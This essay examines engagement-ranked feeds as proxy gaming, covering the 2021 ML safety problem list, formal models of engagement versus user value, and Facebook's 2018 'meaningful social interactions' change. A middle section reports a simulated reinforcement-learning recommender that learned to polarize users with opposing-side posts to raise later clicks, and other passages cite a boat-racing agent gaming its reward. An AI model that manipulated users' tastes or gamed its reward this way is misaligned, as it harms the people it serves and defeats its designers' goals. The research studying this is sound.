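# Recommender systems that optimize engagement as a case of proxy gaming since 2021

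## The recommender example in the 2021 problem list

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from a large stock of posts, videos, songs or products. Unlike a search engine, it does not need a query. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all fill feeds this way. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time that each item will probably get from that person. Each of these recorded behaviours is an engagement signal.

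The signals stand in for things a platform cannot log directly, such as enjoyment, useful news or contact with friends. Researchers call such a stand-in a *proxy*, a measurable quantity optimized in place of a goal that is hard to measure. *Proxy gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that damage it.

In September 2021, four researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a list of open research problems in machine learning (ML). The paper gives feeds as an example of a badly chosen objective and proposes work on recommenders that aim at wellbeing instead of engagement.

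### How a feed gets its order

Most large recommenders go through the same few steps, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, set out with co-authors from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Moderation comes first and removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, a fast and crude filter gathers *candidates*, cutting a stock of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular person is to like it, comment on it, share it, and so on. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

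ranking score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The items with the highest scores go to the top. Many systems then compare items with each other so that a single topic or source does not fill the screen.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose two posts compete for the top place and the model predicts only likes and comments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, both weights 1 | Score, comment weight 15 |
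|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, post A scores slightly higher than post B, but with comments weighted at 15, B scores three times as high as A. The order flips once a comment counts for more than 1.5 likes. The posts and predictions are the same in both cases; only the weights differ, and people at the company choose them. Facebook made a well-known choice of this kind in 2018 in the name of "meaningful social interactions". The formula also ignores the content of comments, so a comment thanking the author adds as much to the score as one insulting her.

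Real formulas are also built around a weighted sum of predicted actions, but they have more parts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up a day-long workshop with people from seven major platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They report that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Some of those terms have nothing to do with engagement, such as a score for the credibility of a source.

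### What engagement is evidence of

Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and that someone *thinks* correlates with value to the user, the platform or others. There are two ways to test whether it does.

A recommender's designers can infer what people want from what they do, which economists call *revealed preference*, or ask them through a survey or a control such as a "not interested" button, which measures *stated preference*. The two can differ for the same post. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

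Platforms also track *retention*, meaning whether users come back, such as the next day. They measure it with *A/B tests*, randomized comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. Ranking by predicted engagement does well in these tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of Twitter users whom the company kept on a roughly reverse-chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) from 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

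These numbers are decent evidence that ranked feeds hold people's attention. They are weaker evidence about the effect of engagement prediction alone, because such tests compare the full production system, with all its other ranking terms, to a chronological feed that usually keeps some quality filters. They also don't show whether ranked feeds are good for users. A defender of engagement can say that returning reveals a preference, and a critic can answer that people also return out of habit.

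### Where the 2021 paper puts feeds

The paper's chapter on alignment (getting ML systems to pursue what people value) covers four difficulties: objectives are hard to specify, they are hard to optimize, proxies for them are brittle, and proxies can have unintended consequences. Feeds appear under the first and last, so the paper doesn't quite use them to illustrate proxy gaming.

In a passage on *value learning*, part of their discussion of specification, Hendrycks and colleagues write that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but "often leave out and work against important human values such as wellbeing". Their criticism is about what gets measured, so it holds even if nobody exploits these metrics.

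The 2021 problem list discusses clickthrough rates, the share of people who click on an item once they see it, under unintended consequences. According to the list, some platforms maximized these rates as an approximation to enjoyment and unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. The list contrasts this kind of case with gaming, since both the party that sets the proxy and the agent that optimizes it can end up in a state that neither intended.

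The proxy-gaming passage comes between the two and does not mention feeds. Its examples are a governor of Delhi who, as the story goes, paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them; students who take easy courses to protect their grade average; academics who chase citation metrics; and a program that scored highly in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

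The placement matters somewhat in practice because an appendix grades each problem by how much progress research could make on it. Unintended consequences get the lowest grade, below both value learning and proxy gaming. A reader who classifies recommender feeds as a problem of unintended consequences should therefore expect less from technical work than one who classifies them as a problem of value learning or proxy gaming.

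The paper offers thin evidence about feeds. The sentence on addiction has no citation. The one on clicks and watch time has four: a study that, according to its title, found that Facebook use predicts declines in young adults' wellbeing, Facebook's own announcement of January 2018, and two earlier papers that Jonathan Stray wrote alone or with others. A finding about Facebook use doesn't show how much of the decline is due to the ranking rather than the rest of the site. A year later, Stray and colleagues called the evidence on social media recommendation and adolescent wellbeing mixed. It is close to obvious that clicks and watch time leave out wellbeing, but the claim that maximizing them lowered the wellbeing of many users went beyond what anyone had shown in 2021.

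### The 2023 restatement

Two years later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey for general readers, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) used YouTube and Facebook as their first AI case of proxy gaming, in which AI systems find loopholes that let them reach the proxy goal while missing the intended one. They argue that time on the platform looks like a sign that people are getting something out of it, but that systems that maximize it often select "enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content", and some people end up with extreme or conspiratorial beliefs. The boat race now appears a few paragraphs later as another case of proxy gaming. For the claim about content selection, they cite the same two Stray papers as in 2021, so the label changed without new evidence.

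*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still pairs the feed with the boat race, listing both under "specification gaming", a near-synonym of proxy gaming. It gives the feed's objective as "maximize user engagement time", which oversimplifies a ranking score with hundreds of terms but is useful for teaching.

The comparison with the boat is imperfect, because a ranking model of the kind described above exploits no loophole when it forecasts correctly. The boat program learned by trial and error to collect points, and it found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over without finishing the race. The ranking model is trained to make accurate forecasts: if it gives a comment a 5% chance, comments should follow about 5% of the time. If it correctly forecasts that a post will draw fifty furious replies, the problem begins when the platform sorts by that forecast and counts those replies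 as good.

Proxy gaming, broadly defined, is raising a proxy without serving the goal, so a feed that raises engagement in this way qualifies. The narrower 2021 usage requires someone or something to find a flaw in the proxy, and whether a feed meets that requirement depends on which part of the system one examines.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2021 list), sorts bad proxies into three types, and the two invented posts can illustrate all of them. If likes and comments both matter but a weight of 15 is too high for a comment, the error is *misweighting*, the only one of the three that better weights would fix. If the platform wanted conversation but counted all comments, including quarrels, the error is *ontological*, because the proxy uses the wrong quantities to capture the concept. If the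 score covers this evening's session but the goal concerns the user's year, the proxy's *scope* is too narrow.

### Three optimizers

At least three parties push a feed's proxy upward, and they work on different things at different speeds.

Within a single visit, the ranking model and the sorting step pick the handful of highest-scoring items from perhaps a thousand candidates, which magnifies even a small gap between score and value at the top of the feed. A slower effect arises because the model learns from clicks on items that it helped to place on the screen. Hendrycks and colleagues name such feedback loops as a hazard to users of recommender systems.

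Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform might be said to "maximize" something. The lowest level is the predicted actions in the ranking formula. The second is the metrics that decide whether a new feature launches, typically after an A/B test of one or two weeks. The third is team goals, which the company checks over six to twelve months against users who did not receive the new features. The highest is company-wide numbers such as daily active users and revenue. A company that runs many launch tests over weeks and months and keeps the winners is carrying out a search, which can arrive at an outrage-heavy feed even if no engineer set out to build one. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

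In a second passage on feeds, the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues describes a "survival of the most addictive", in which companies keep and refine the formats and algorithms that hook users and drop the rest, and companies that refuse to do this lose out to rivals. This is plausible, but the overview again cites the study of Facebook use and wellbeing, which is not about competition between platforms. The workshop also gives some reason for doubt. Most platforms put substantial ranking weight on measures of quality, which reduces engagement at least in the short run, and participants generally believed that many of these measures raise retention in the long run.

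Creators also adapt what they post to whatever the feed rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) makes the standard point that clickbait and misinformation multiply when recommenders optimize for clicks. In 2019, Facebook found internally that people outside America, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost content that had already drawn high engagement. The Integrity Institute, an organization for people who work on platform safety, reviewed the lists of the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook published over 2021 and 2022. It found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the content was unoriginal.

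These page owners acted almost exactly like the cobra breeders in the Delhi story. They saw what was rewarded and produced it. This part of the feed case comes closest to the 2021 paper's account of proxy gaming, and it did not require a sophisticated ranking model.

### The remedies, and the trouble with time

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed three lines of research relevant to feeds. The most direct is to give recommenders the goal of wellbeing instead of engagement. This first requires models of what people find pleasant and how the things they see affect their inner states. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) pursued this by estimating viewers' wellbeing from videos, and lists engagement and watch time among the inadequate proxies it aims to replace.

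A learned measure of wellbeing is still a proxy. If one neural network scores items for wellbeing and another system searches for items with high scores, the second system will do best by finding the first one's mistakes, much as an attacker can find small changes to an image that make a classifier misread it. The second proposal is therefore to make learned objectives withstand optimization and to test them regularly for loopholes. On a feed, much of the optimization pressure would come from creators.

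The third is monitoring, which uses detectors to flag unexpected behaviour and help people decide when to step in. The paper develops this idea mainly for systems that might deceive the humans who approve their outputs, so it applies less directly to feeds, but a detector for copied posts or sudden changes in which posts rank highest would be a similar approach.

None of this does much to constrain the company, which decides the objective. The chapter acknowledges this at the start, noting that firms that do not solely pursue the public interest may set the goals of future systems. It then turns to the technical problems that would remain even with ideal goals.

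*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* says that short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so a system that improves wellbeing in small, immediate steps may end up serving impulsive pleasure. The system therefore has to optimize over long periods, which makes it harder to test quickly and improve in rounds.

This is a serious obstacle when launch tests last one or two weeks, and two cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected show that it arises even for much simpler goals. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking it used for a random group of users, chiefly those against clickbait and pages built to farm advertising. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks,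 but by three months watch time had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. In both cases a short test would have favoured the feed that did worse over time. The platforms log these measures automatically, but to run the same comparison for wellbeing, a company would have to keep asking people how they are for months or years.

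## Why engagement and user value come apart: three models

The Facebook and YouTube tests don't explain why engagement diverges from user value, but three formal models offer different explanations: the ranking score leaves something out, users make inconsistent choices, or the feed can change its users. The difference matters because a remedy that works in one model can fail in another.

### What the score leaves out

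Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built the simplest of the three models in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A designer values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can include only some of them in the objective. Every attribute uses some of the same limited resources, and an optimizer raises the objective as far as those resources allow.

In the example, the designer of a feed cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit representing the user's finite attention and the space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the score includes only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and wellbeing. The values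 below are invented but obey the same limit.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the score also raises true value, because the first units of revenue use little of the budget. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13. After the midpoint, each further gain in revenue takes away more true value than it adds. The score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would miss the decline. Between the last two rows, the score rises by 1% and true value falls by 12%.

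Diversity uses limited resources but adds nothing to the score, so as long as any diversity remains, the optimizer can cut it and shift those resources to revenue. This leads to the first theorem: if the process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value.

Even the lowest possible value may be tolerable. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1. The stronger theorem, that true value eventually falls below any given level, needs two more conditions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do that much harm. Second, trade-offs must get worse the further they go, so that no direction of change stays both feasible and acceptable forever. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value has to be *compact*.) Diminishing returns or rising costs can satisfy the second condition. If the limit applied to the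 plain sum of the four numbers instead of their squares, a unit of diversity could always be traded for a unit of revenue, and the optimizer could remove all the diversity without changing the total.

When both conditions hold, the result applies to every optimizer, however well built. Feeds plausibly meet the condition on trade-offs, since attention is limited and the tenth video on a subject is usually worth less than the first. It is much less clear how far ranking alone can lower community wellbeing. The single shared budget is also a strong assumption, since YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos apparently did not reduce its watch time in the long run.

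Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to prevent the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. This requires holding constant a long and partly unknown list of attributes. The second is to keep changing the score. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement quality are the right two attributes to reward, because a unit of budget adds the most value there. This stops being true at the midpoint, and a designer who stops optimizing or rewrites the score at that moment keeps the whole gain.

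The guarantee behind the second remedy requires an optimizer that wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to how often the designer reviews it. It also assumes that the designer can see all four attributes at each review. But she left one out because it was so hard to measure, and that difficulty is most of the problem for a feed.

### Users who scroll on against their own wishes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from users' choices, which that model leaves out. They assume the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the pursuit of advertising money can't explain what goes wrong. The platform mistakenly treats time spent as evidence of value, like a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because it is empty. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guests loved the chips or would prefer that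 someone take the bowl away.

Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and items arrive one at a time. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as that side is still interested.
- *W* is the price of time, meaning what the user would have gained by doing something else during one item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
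- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two parts. The user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that come p/(1 − p) extra items, which bring the reflective side nothing and cost it W each:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

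value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Users know roughly what a visit is worth to them, and if that value is negative they don't open the app.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items and gains 1 on each. The table shows what happens as the platform switches to more moreish content and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
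| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

In an A/B test on session length, every step down to the fourth row would count as an improvement, and then the user would quit, which the authors call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions has zero value to the user. Yet a feed with p = 0 and q = 0.9 also produces ten-item sessions, and those are worth 10, so session length alone isn't enough to distinguish the two feeds.

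Moreishness isn't always bad, since more gripping items may also be better. Suppose v is 2 + p instead of 2 in the same example. The best feed for the user then has a moreishness of about 0.55, and its sessions last 6.2 items and are worth 6.5 to the user. A platform that maximizes session length would raise moreishness to about 0.90, where sessions last 14.5 items and are worth nothing to the user.

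Higher engagement can mean less value for the user even when no impulse is involved. If we subtract 1 per item for the user's time, two items worth 5 each leave a gain of 8, while five items worth 2 each leave a gain of 5. A long series of instructional videos can have this effect when one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the feed with the longest sessions falls short of the best one only because it is more moreish or because it holds interest for longer at a lower value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length comes close to the best result for the user. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the content that the platform can choose from.

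A platform can look for signs that its content is moreish. One sign is long sessions combined with a falling number of visitors. Another is that many people leave after the platform suggests a break, because a break gives their reflective side a chance to act.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones and the impulsive side's fun counts for nothing, which a defender of engagement could reasonably dispute. The second is that users foresee how a visit will go, which is necessary for the sudden exit. The model doesn't include habit formation, and people with a strong habit might keep opening the app after it had stopped being worthwhile, in which case the platform wouldn't even get the warning of a lost user.

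### Return visits as evidence of value

Opening an app tends to be more deliberate than scrolling to the next item. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research lab FAIR, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to use this difference by inferring value to users from when they return.

They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, a random process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Each session gives two boosts to the rate of future visits, one from its moreishness and one from its value to the reflective side. The crucial assumption is that the boost from moreishness fades faster, at a rate of 4 in most of the simulations, compared with 1 for the boost from value. If both trigger the same number of extra visits in total, the moreish boost is four times as strong just after the session but only a fifth as strong one unit of time later. Visits that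 come long after a session are therefore mostly evidence of value.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits determines both a user's impulsive tastes and their reflective ones. The two fading rates must differ, the sessions must cover enough kinds of content, and what the feed shows must not depend on the timing of the user's past visits. The last condition would be hard to meet in a working feed, which usually picks items based on past visits.

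They tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own model. Ranking by the estimated reflective taste reached the highest possible value. Ranking by a blend of the two tastes, which stood in for engagement, reached about half that, even when the tastes conflicted only mildly. The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user, equivalent to opening an app ten times a day for about 280 years. A platform could pool data from people with similar behaviour, as the paper suggests in a footnote.

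If a person opens the app every morning out of habit, regardless of what it showed the day before, those visits go into the model's constant base rate, and no item gets credit for them. But when moreish items build a habit that fades as slowly as value does, habit and value boost later visits in similar ways and are hard to tell apart. In the simulations, the errors in the estimated tastes became very large when the two faded at the same rate.

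The result would be even worse if the boost from habit lasted longer than the boost from value. The method has no independent measure of value and labels whichever boost fades more slowly as value, so it would classify habit-forming items as valuable and recommend more of them.

Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model and concede that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They cite studies that found a positive correlation between value and long-term retention, so they expect their estimates to be a better guide to user value than engagement is, at least on average. That seems reasonable, but the expectation fails for compulsive users. They also warn that a platform can raise its number of daily active users by appealing only to impulse, which is a problem for companies that use retention as a target.

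### Changing the user

The models so far assume that the user's tastes stay fixed. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) examine what happens when recommendations change those tastes. They study a recommender trained by *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error to maximize the total reward over a sequence of actions. Such a system can accept a bad result now for better ones later, whereas a ranker that sorts by the next predicted click has no incentive to do so.

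They draw a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the recorded behaviour (say, clicks), and that behaviour determines the reward. This is the intended path. But clicks also depend on the user's actual interests, which the system never records. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. And since what people read can change their interests, there is a second path, from recommendation to interests to later clicks to reward.

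*User tampering* follows that second path. It is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by shifting the user's interests. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The second definition is stricter because a system may be able to raise its reward by tampering but not learn to do so.

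Changing users' tastes to get more clicks differs from the better-known worry that an AI system will tamper with its own reward function. The reward function stays as the designers wrote it and the clicks are real, but the system has changed the tastes that produce them, so several fixes proposed for reward tampering don't carry over. One that might is to reward the system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user's tastes predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. But then a user who became interested in politics on her own would still see hardly any political content, and nobody knows how to reliably distinguish that kind of change from one the feed induced.

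In this small simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. There are five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. A strong-left user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side goes up, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on experiments with social media users.

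Tampering can increase total clicks under this rule. The size of the increase in the simulation is random, but suppose it is always 10%. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts yields 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first yields less than one click from those seven, but it raises the user's click rate for left-wing posts to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then yield about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. With only five recommendations, showing right-wing posts first would never increase the total.

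The trained system learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the sequence to identify them, showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter despite the poor click rate, and then showed them mainly left-wing posts until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did neither with centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect. The same pattern appeared with simulated users who weren't in the training.

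A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten posts at random and then sticking with whichever source had the best click rate. Tampering therefore wasn't necessary for a good score, but repeated training runs still produced it. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the ten random posts will include some from the opposing side, which polarize the user a little by accident.

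These results show that an algorithm of this type can learn to tamper when tampering works, but not that any deployed feed does so. The researchers wrote the polarization rule themselves and chose a simple learning method that provably converges on the best strategy. The larger neural-network versions used for real recommendation problems don't have that guarantee. The researchers describe their environment as highly abstracted and call for tests with more sources, longer sequences and more realistic users. To check a real system against their stricter definition, a company would have to retrain it on simulated users whose interests never change, then compare its recommendations with those of the original system, which are the only ones outsiders can see.

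The incentive may also arise outside reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues on how such shifts can emerge when training keeps the best performers from a population of models. A company does something similar when it keeps the versions that win its launch tests, and if it judges them over many months, it could in principle select for feeds that change their users.

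### Survey answers in place of engagement

An obvious response to all three models is to ask people what they thought of a post and rank by predicted answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts little benefit from replacing the old score with a survey. Suppose the survey captures engagement quality and community wellbeing but omits revenue and diversity. Fully optimizing for it leads to the same total of 14.1, with losses in different attributes. Adding the survey to the old score works better, because the combined score includes three of the four attributes. The total then ends at 17.3, above the starting feed but below the best possible 20. A real survey would also miss effects on people other than the respondent, since asking whether a post was worth someone's time will rarely reveal how it affected the community.

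Of the three models, the two-selves model gives the most support to surveys. If survey answers match what the reflective side thinks, ranking by them picks the feed worth 10 over the feed worth nothing, though both hold people for ten items. In the example where moreish items were also better, ranking by surveys would shorten sessions from 14.5 items to 6.2 and raise their value from nothing to 6.5. But surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out when engagement can be trusted, for instance by checking whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. The same check would help with return visits, because it could show whether the slowly fading boost is value or habit.

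However, users' survey answers may not come purely from their reflective side. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model each item as having an *enrichment*, its inherent value to the user, and a *temptation*, its immediate pull. Users choose items, and later rate them, by a weighted mix of the two, with enrichment counting for more in the rating. Say a documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, and a gossip clip has 3 and 9. A user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 when choosing will pick the clip, by 7.2 to 3.8. If the weight rises to 0.6 in the survey, the documentary wins by 5.6 to 5.4. If it rises only to 0.5, the clip still wins, by 6 to 5, and ranking by survey would still favor the less enriching item.

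Even perfect ratings don't ensure that anyone watches a documentary. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. A service that recommends only enriching items can lose people to something worse elsewhere, so they would rank items by how much enrichment users will probably end up getting, including from what they might do off the platform. They think this applies more to YouTube and Netflix than to social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

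Surveys help least with tampering, because a recommender rewarded for survey answers can still increase its reward by changing users' interests. If polarized users gave higher ratings to posts from their own side, the simulated recommender could use the same strategy as before to get higher ratings instead of more clicks. It might also learn to make people easier to please. A ranker that sorts posts only by the predicted response to the next post, whether a survey answer or a click, has no incentive to do either.

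## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how its News Feed ranked posts and gave users' wellbeing as the reason. The company had first surveyed people and used their answers to help set the weights on comments, shares and other behaviour. The new feed therefore still ranked posts by engagement, but with different weights.

Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager until May 2021, whose lawyers gave internal documents to Congress and the US financial regulator. The *Wall Street Journal* published its first stories based on them that September, and a consortium of 17 news organizations followed in October. Many of the documents are posts from an internal message board where employees argued. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity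 staff, which works on harmful content, warned that outsiders easily misread the documents. They are good evidence of which metrics Facebook used and what its researchers told it, but weaker evidence that the researchers were right.

### Two reasons for a new score

Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that the feed would favour what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research finding that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

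Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the planned feed as "less about consuming media in isolation". He also told CNN that the company was slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions. Facebook thus publicly conceded that time spent was a flawed proxy, more than three years before the same criticism of watch time appeared in the 2021 problem list.

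The company had another reason for the change, which it publicized less. Citing internal memos, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Users had been writing fewer posts about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether, and a data scientist later admitted that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

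The two reasons are compatible. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But because both were reasons to seek more comments, it was easy to count a rise in comments as a success on both.

### What a comment was worth

Facebook called the new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. It gave points to each interaction that a post produced, and the ranking tried to bring about as many points as possible. The staff who designed it had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN, took these values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note:

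| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions, comments and reshares, but list some event replies at 5 points and others at 30. "Significant" meant having at least five tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and shares, a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

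An invented example shows how the points add up. A friend's baby photo gets 40 likes and two significant comments, all from friends. Assuming friends' interactions count in full, the photo scores 100 points. A political article gets 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 significant comments, all between strangers. These add up to 655 points, which the multiplier for strangers reduces by 70% to about 197, still almost twice the photo's score.

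Facebook based the weights partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many also put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but Facebook still counted a reshare without text as five likes.

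Analysts also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more original posts people would write as a result. Some of the evidence behind the weights therefore measured what keeps people posting rather than what they find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organization, pointed out to CNN that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A survey about feedback from friends can't measure whether readers benefit from seeing an argument among strangers.

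Before launch, at least one employee asked on the message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee draws a few likes, while one about a politician punching another draws angry faces. Colleagues answered that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote posts that solicit engagement.

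### Results on Facebook's own measures

The change did much of what the business wanted. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018. Both could be true if the fall came from people spending less time on other parts of Facebook.

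Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. One memo found that people considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

Facebook also began to retreat from the new metric where it hurt usage. In April 2018, the company found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and that it could make up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September, it was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased *sessions*, the number of times people open Facebook. The change was supposed to reduce passive video for the sake of wellbeing, so the return of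 passive video within months in some countries suggests that Facebook put usage first.

### Publishers and parties learn the score

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

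He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but his complaint led Facebook's researchers to look further. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher also examined 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher expected some publishers to do the right thing and others to maximize profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

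This finding is a correlation. A shocking story could attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other, and people may well have clicked on such stories before 2018. The change added a reward for the comments themselves. Publishers could respond to that reward without knowing that a comment earned 30 points, because they could see from their own traffic figures which posts did well.

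Political parties gave the most direct accounts of changing what they posted, which two Facebook researchers collected in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but that ultimately "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

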